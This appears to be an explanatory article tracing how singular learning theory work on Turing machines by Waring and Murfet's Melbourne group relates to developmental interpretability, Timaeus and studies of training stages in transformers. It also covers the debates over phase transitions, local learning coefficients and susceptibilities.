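The inequality is only an upper bound, and for program synthesis it may be a loose one. The λ log n term is the description length needed to specify w∗ more and more precisely as the data accumulate. If w∗ is an ordinary Turing machine code, a program can contain that code directly, and the length this adds doesn't grow with n.

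## How is this work connected to developmental interpretability?

Developmental interpretability is a research programme that studies how structure forms in neural networks during training. Murfet and several AI alignment researchers launched it in 2023, less than two years after Waring finished his thesis. Its main measuring tool is the learning coefficient λ. The two lines of work share people and mathematics, but there is much less evidence that the research on neural networks used any result about Turing machines.

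### The Melbourne group and metauni

Murfet's group began working on program synthesis and neural networks at about the same time, so the work on neural networks didn't begin as an extension of Waring's. The Rising Sea lists *Geometry of Program Synthesis* and *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* as preprints from October 2020. The group's master's theses also covered both subjects. Liam Carroll completed *Phase transitions in neural networks* in October 2021, the same month as Waring's thesis. Spencer Wong's thesis on the algebraic geometry of two-layer networks followed in May 2022, and Matthew Farrugia-Roberts's *Structural Degeneracy in Neural Networks* in October 2022.

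Several of these people also met on metauni, a community that has held seminars in virtual 3D spaces on the game platform Roblox since January 2021. James Clift built its first working whiteboards. Murfet ran a seminar there on Watanabe's theory, and the seminar was still on the schedule in May 2025. Farrugia-Roberts ran a reading group on AI safety, and Troiani co-organised seminars on logic and category theory.

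The early sessions of Murfet's seminar on singular learning theory work towards Watanabe's main theorems, and later ones discuss scaling laws and in-context learning (how a language model picks up a pattern from its prompt). Two of the recordings have Farrugia-Roberts's name in their titles, and one of these is of a session on the master's thesis. Of the first 25 sessions, 23 have titles that mention neither Waring nor Turing machines, but this is only weak evidence that Waring never spoke there, because most titles don't name a speaker.

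Carroll brought the subject to a wider audience in June 2023 with *Distilling Singular Learning Theory* (Carroll, 2023), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. The posts explain the free energy formula and why neural networks are singular models. Carroll called the theory's possible application to alignment "still speculative" and had planned a final post about it. A note added to the series refers readers to the announcement of developmental interpretability instead.

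### How the theory reached AI alignment

The idea of working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, came from outside the group. Murfet told Daniel Filan (2024), in episode *31* of the podcast AXRP, that the researcher Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel had emailed to ask how SLT might apply to alignment. Murfet didn't reply to the first email, and later answered that SLT probably wasn't useful for it. Further reading about alignment and the fast progress of AI changed Murfet's mind. Other people helped too, including Farrugia-Roberts, who Murfet said probably cared about alignment the most of anyone in the group.

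Murfet also gave two reasons for the earlier move to deep learning: AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, and an early paper on how performance improves with scale. In this account, Murfet mentioned having worked on linear logic for years beforehand, but didn't mention Turing machines.

The SLT and alignment communities met in June 2023 at a two-week summit, which the Topos Institute (2023) announced as a week of tutorials followed by a week of research talks. In *Singular Learning Theory (SLT)*, Carroll mentions giving a talk there on phase transitions. On 12 July, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) set out the new programme in *Towards Developmental Interpretability*. Murfet was one of its four authors.

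In October of that year, Jesse Hoogland and others announced Timaeus, a research organisation that started with a grant of $142,000 and credited Murfet with establishing its agenda. Carroll went on to work at the Gradient Institute in Australia in a post that Timaeus helps to fund, according to the institute's *Liam Carroll* page. Waring went back to logic with a doctorate in Rome, after a period of research on conservation and biosecurity, according to Waring's personal website. One of the doctoral supervisors is Thomas Ehrhard, whose notion of a derivative Clift and Murfet had used for Turing machines.

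### From Bayesian phases to stages of training

Mechanistic interpretability usually takes a fully trained network and looks for the features it represents and the circuits that compute with them. Hoogland and colleagues proposed following the network through training and looking for when new structure appears. They compare this to developmental biology, which explains an organism by how it grows from an embryo.

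Developmental interpretability starts from the same trade-off that lets a wrong program with a low λ outweigh the correct one until there are enough examples. In SLT, this switch from one to the other is a phase transition. Murfet gave Filan a simplified version for networks. Suppose the loss is a sum of ten squares near its best minimum, so that λ = 5 there, and a sum of eight near a slightly worse minimum, so that λ = 4. A Bayesian learner favours the worse but simpler solution when it has little data, and moves to the better one with more data. If the better solution also had the lower λ, the learner would favour it from the start, apart from lower-order terms, and there would be no transition.

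Developers train real networks not by Bayesian inference but by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a single set of parameters. There is no general theorem that its path follows the Bayesian posterior. Hoogland and colleagues conjectured that most sudden changes seen during training are nevertheless phase transitions in the sense of SLT, because the same loss landscape shapes both gradient descent and the posterior.

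The discussion under the Timaeus announcement describes a way to test this. Suppose training takes a network from one region of parameters to another with a lower loss. If λ is higher in the second region, a Bayesian learner should make the same move at some number of examples. Researchers compare the two regions by estimating the local learning coefficient, which is λ for the region around the network's current parameters.

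A commenter in the same discussion doubted that phase transitions were established outside toy models. A loss curve can fall in an S-shape for other reasons, such as when several components have to improve together. The person who replied conceded that nobody had yet shown a Bayesian phase transition in a non-toy network, but maintained that one could be "reasonably confident" such transitions exist.

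### Evidence from transformers

*The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024) applied the idea to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Timaeus lists six authors, including Hoogland, Murfet and two former Melbourne students, Carroll and Farrugia-Roberts. The revised version is titled *Loss landscape degeneracy drives stagewise development in transformers*.

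The researchers studied a language model with 3 million parameters and a transformer with 50,000 parameters that performs linear regression. They tracked the local learning coefficient during training. They also recorded the networks' outputs at successive checkpoints and extracted the main directions in which these outputs changed, a method they call essential dynamics. In both networks they found stages that nobody had identified before.

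Murfet told Filan that the language model went through four or five stages, most of them hard to see in the loss curve. Filan objected that they are slightly visible there. Murfet agreed, but said it would have felt like "tea leaf reading" to interpret those small bumps without the other measurements.

Timaeus reported in February 2024, in its first progress report, that the changes were consistent with Bayesian phase transitions but not necessarily fast when measured in training steps, so the team began to call them "developmental stages". The original proposal had depended on phase transitions being easy to find, but Timaeus still expected enough important structure to form in stages for the approach to work.

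The study is good evidence that λ changes as a network develops, but weaker evidence that λ tracks particular structures. λ and behaviour can change at the same time without one change explaining the other, and a single number for the whole network can't show which part has changed.

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) dealt with the second problem in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. Their refined coefficients apply to individual components of a network. They used them to track how attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, became different from each other and took on specialised roles in a two-layer, attention-only transformer. This is closer to the aim of the work on Turing machines, since it connects the local geometry to identifiable parts of a computation. But researchers have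 to find out what each part of a trained network does, whereas a Turing machine's rule table is given.

According to a review of 2024 on Murfet's Alignment Forum page, Timaeus has since scaled the main techniques to models with billions of parameters. Researchers also study quantities other than λ, such as susceptibilities. *Towards Spectroscopy*, a January 2026 paper by Gordon and colleagues listed on the research community's website, Developmental Interpretability, is about clusters of susceptibilities in language models. Snikkers and colleagues adopted susceptibilities for their automata, so here a method went from neural networks to Turing machines.

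### What came from the Turing machine work

The clearest link in the other direction is that Hoogland and colleagues cite Waring when they compare developmental interpretability with the Curry–Howard correspondence, a result in logic. In one simple model of computation, a program can be identified with a record of how it was built from basic parts by fixed rules. Hoogland and colleagues hope to read a network's history of phase transitions as a similar record, in which each transition is one step of the construction. They credit Clift and colleagues and Waring with "preliminary work in this direction for a different class of singular learning machines".

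That sentence credits the earlier work with a related idea but takes no theorem or method from it. The experiments on transformers didn't need any either, because researchers can estimate λ for a network without noisy codes, linear logic or a universal Turing machine.

Murfet described a different role for the Turing machine work in slides from November 2023, which list Waring's thesis first in the references. He asked whether trained neural networks are programs, and what the logical structure of a learning process might be. Logic would be a setting where researchers already know what "structure" means, and a theory that worked there might give "hints" about other learning machines. Murfet expected to see features such as symmetry and modularity in the geometry, but added that "we lack examples". The 2026 study of automata has since provided some examples.

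Timaeus's February 2024 report also describes "geometry of program synthesis" as a new research direction, separate from developmental interpretability, for studying which solutions a learner tends to favour. Timaeus called it an ambitious, multi-year programme that still had to be outlined. This suggests that the results on Turing machines had not yet guided the experiments on transformers.

The connection was still mostly a hope in November 2025. According to the abstract of a talk on structural Bayesianism, published by the University of Sydney, the work suggests a mathematical path towards understanding neural networks. Shallow Review's outside survey of AI safety research does group the two together, listing *Programs as Singularities* among papers on neural networks under *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability*.

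### Are neural networks programs?

Some researchers think that training a neural network is itself a kind of program synthesis. If they are right, the two subjects have more than mathematics in common. A favourite example is a small transformer that learns addition modulo 113, in which numbers wrap around after 112 as hours do on a clock. The network is trained on only some of the possible sums. It first memorises these and fails on the rest, then much later begins to get the rest right too. By then its weights represent numbers as positions on circles, and it adds two numbers by adding their angles.

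The network learned this method from sums and answers alone. The memorised solution already fitted the training data almost perfectly, so something other than the training loss must have favoured the general one. Internal model selection, which favours a lower λ, may explain this. In the comments on the Timaeus announcement, the reply to the commenter who doubted phase transitions also cited a post by Nina Rimsky and Dmitry Vaintrob on modular addition as evidence for a Bayesian phase transition in this setting.

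One worked example can't show that networks generally learn programs, and it is unclear what would count as a program inside a large network. In a review posted under Hoogland and colleagues' article, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy identified two more gaps. SLT describes ideal Bayesian inference, which no computer can carry out for large models, so it has to be extended to stochastic gradient descent or another practical method. It also doesn't explain what is special about neural networks compared with other singular models. Kosoy suggested looking for a relation between a network's λ and other measures of simplicity. The bounds connecting λ with program length are such a relation, but for Turing machines rather than neural networks. Kosoy still considered the research programme one of the most interesting in alignment, and would have emphasised explaining generalisation more than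 phase transitions.

Murfet's argument that SLT matters for AI safety also centres on generalisation. Developers try to align a model largely by choosing its training data, for instance by adding examples of good behaviour. But the model may learn general skills such as planning more deeply than the desired behaviour, in which case a change of circumstances could break the behaviour and leave the skills intact. Murfet hopes researchers could one day use geometric quantities like λ to measure which structures are robust. Filan replied that it wasn't obvious how SLT would do this, and Murfet called it a motivating story without much support so far.

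Hoogland and colleagues suggest a more immediate use: if researchers could detect when a dangerous structure forms, they might intervene or stop the training run. Tests of a model's outputs can't guarantee that it works as intended, because different computations can produce the same answers. Timaeus expected the separate work on program synthesis to help explain goal-directedness and power-seeking, though neither this argument nor the one about training is Waring's.
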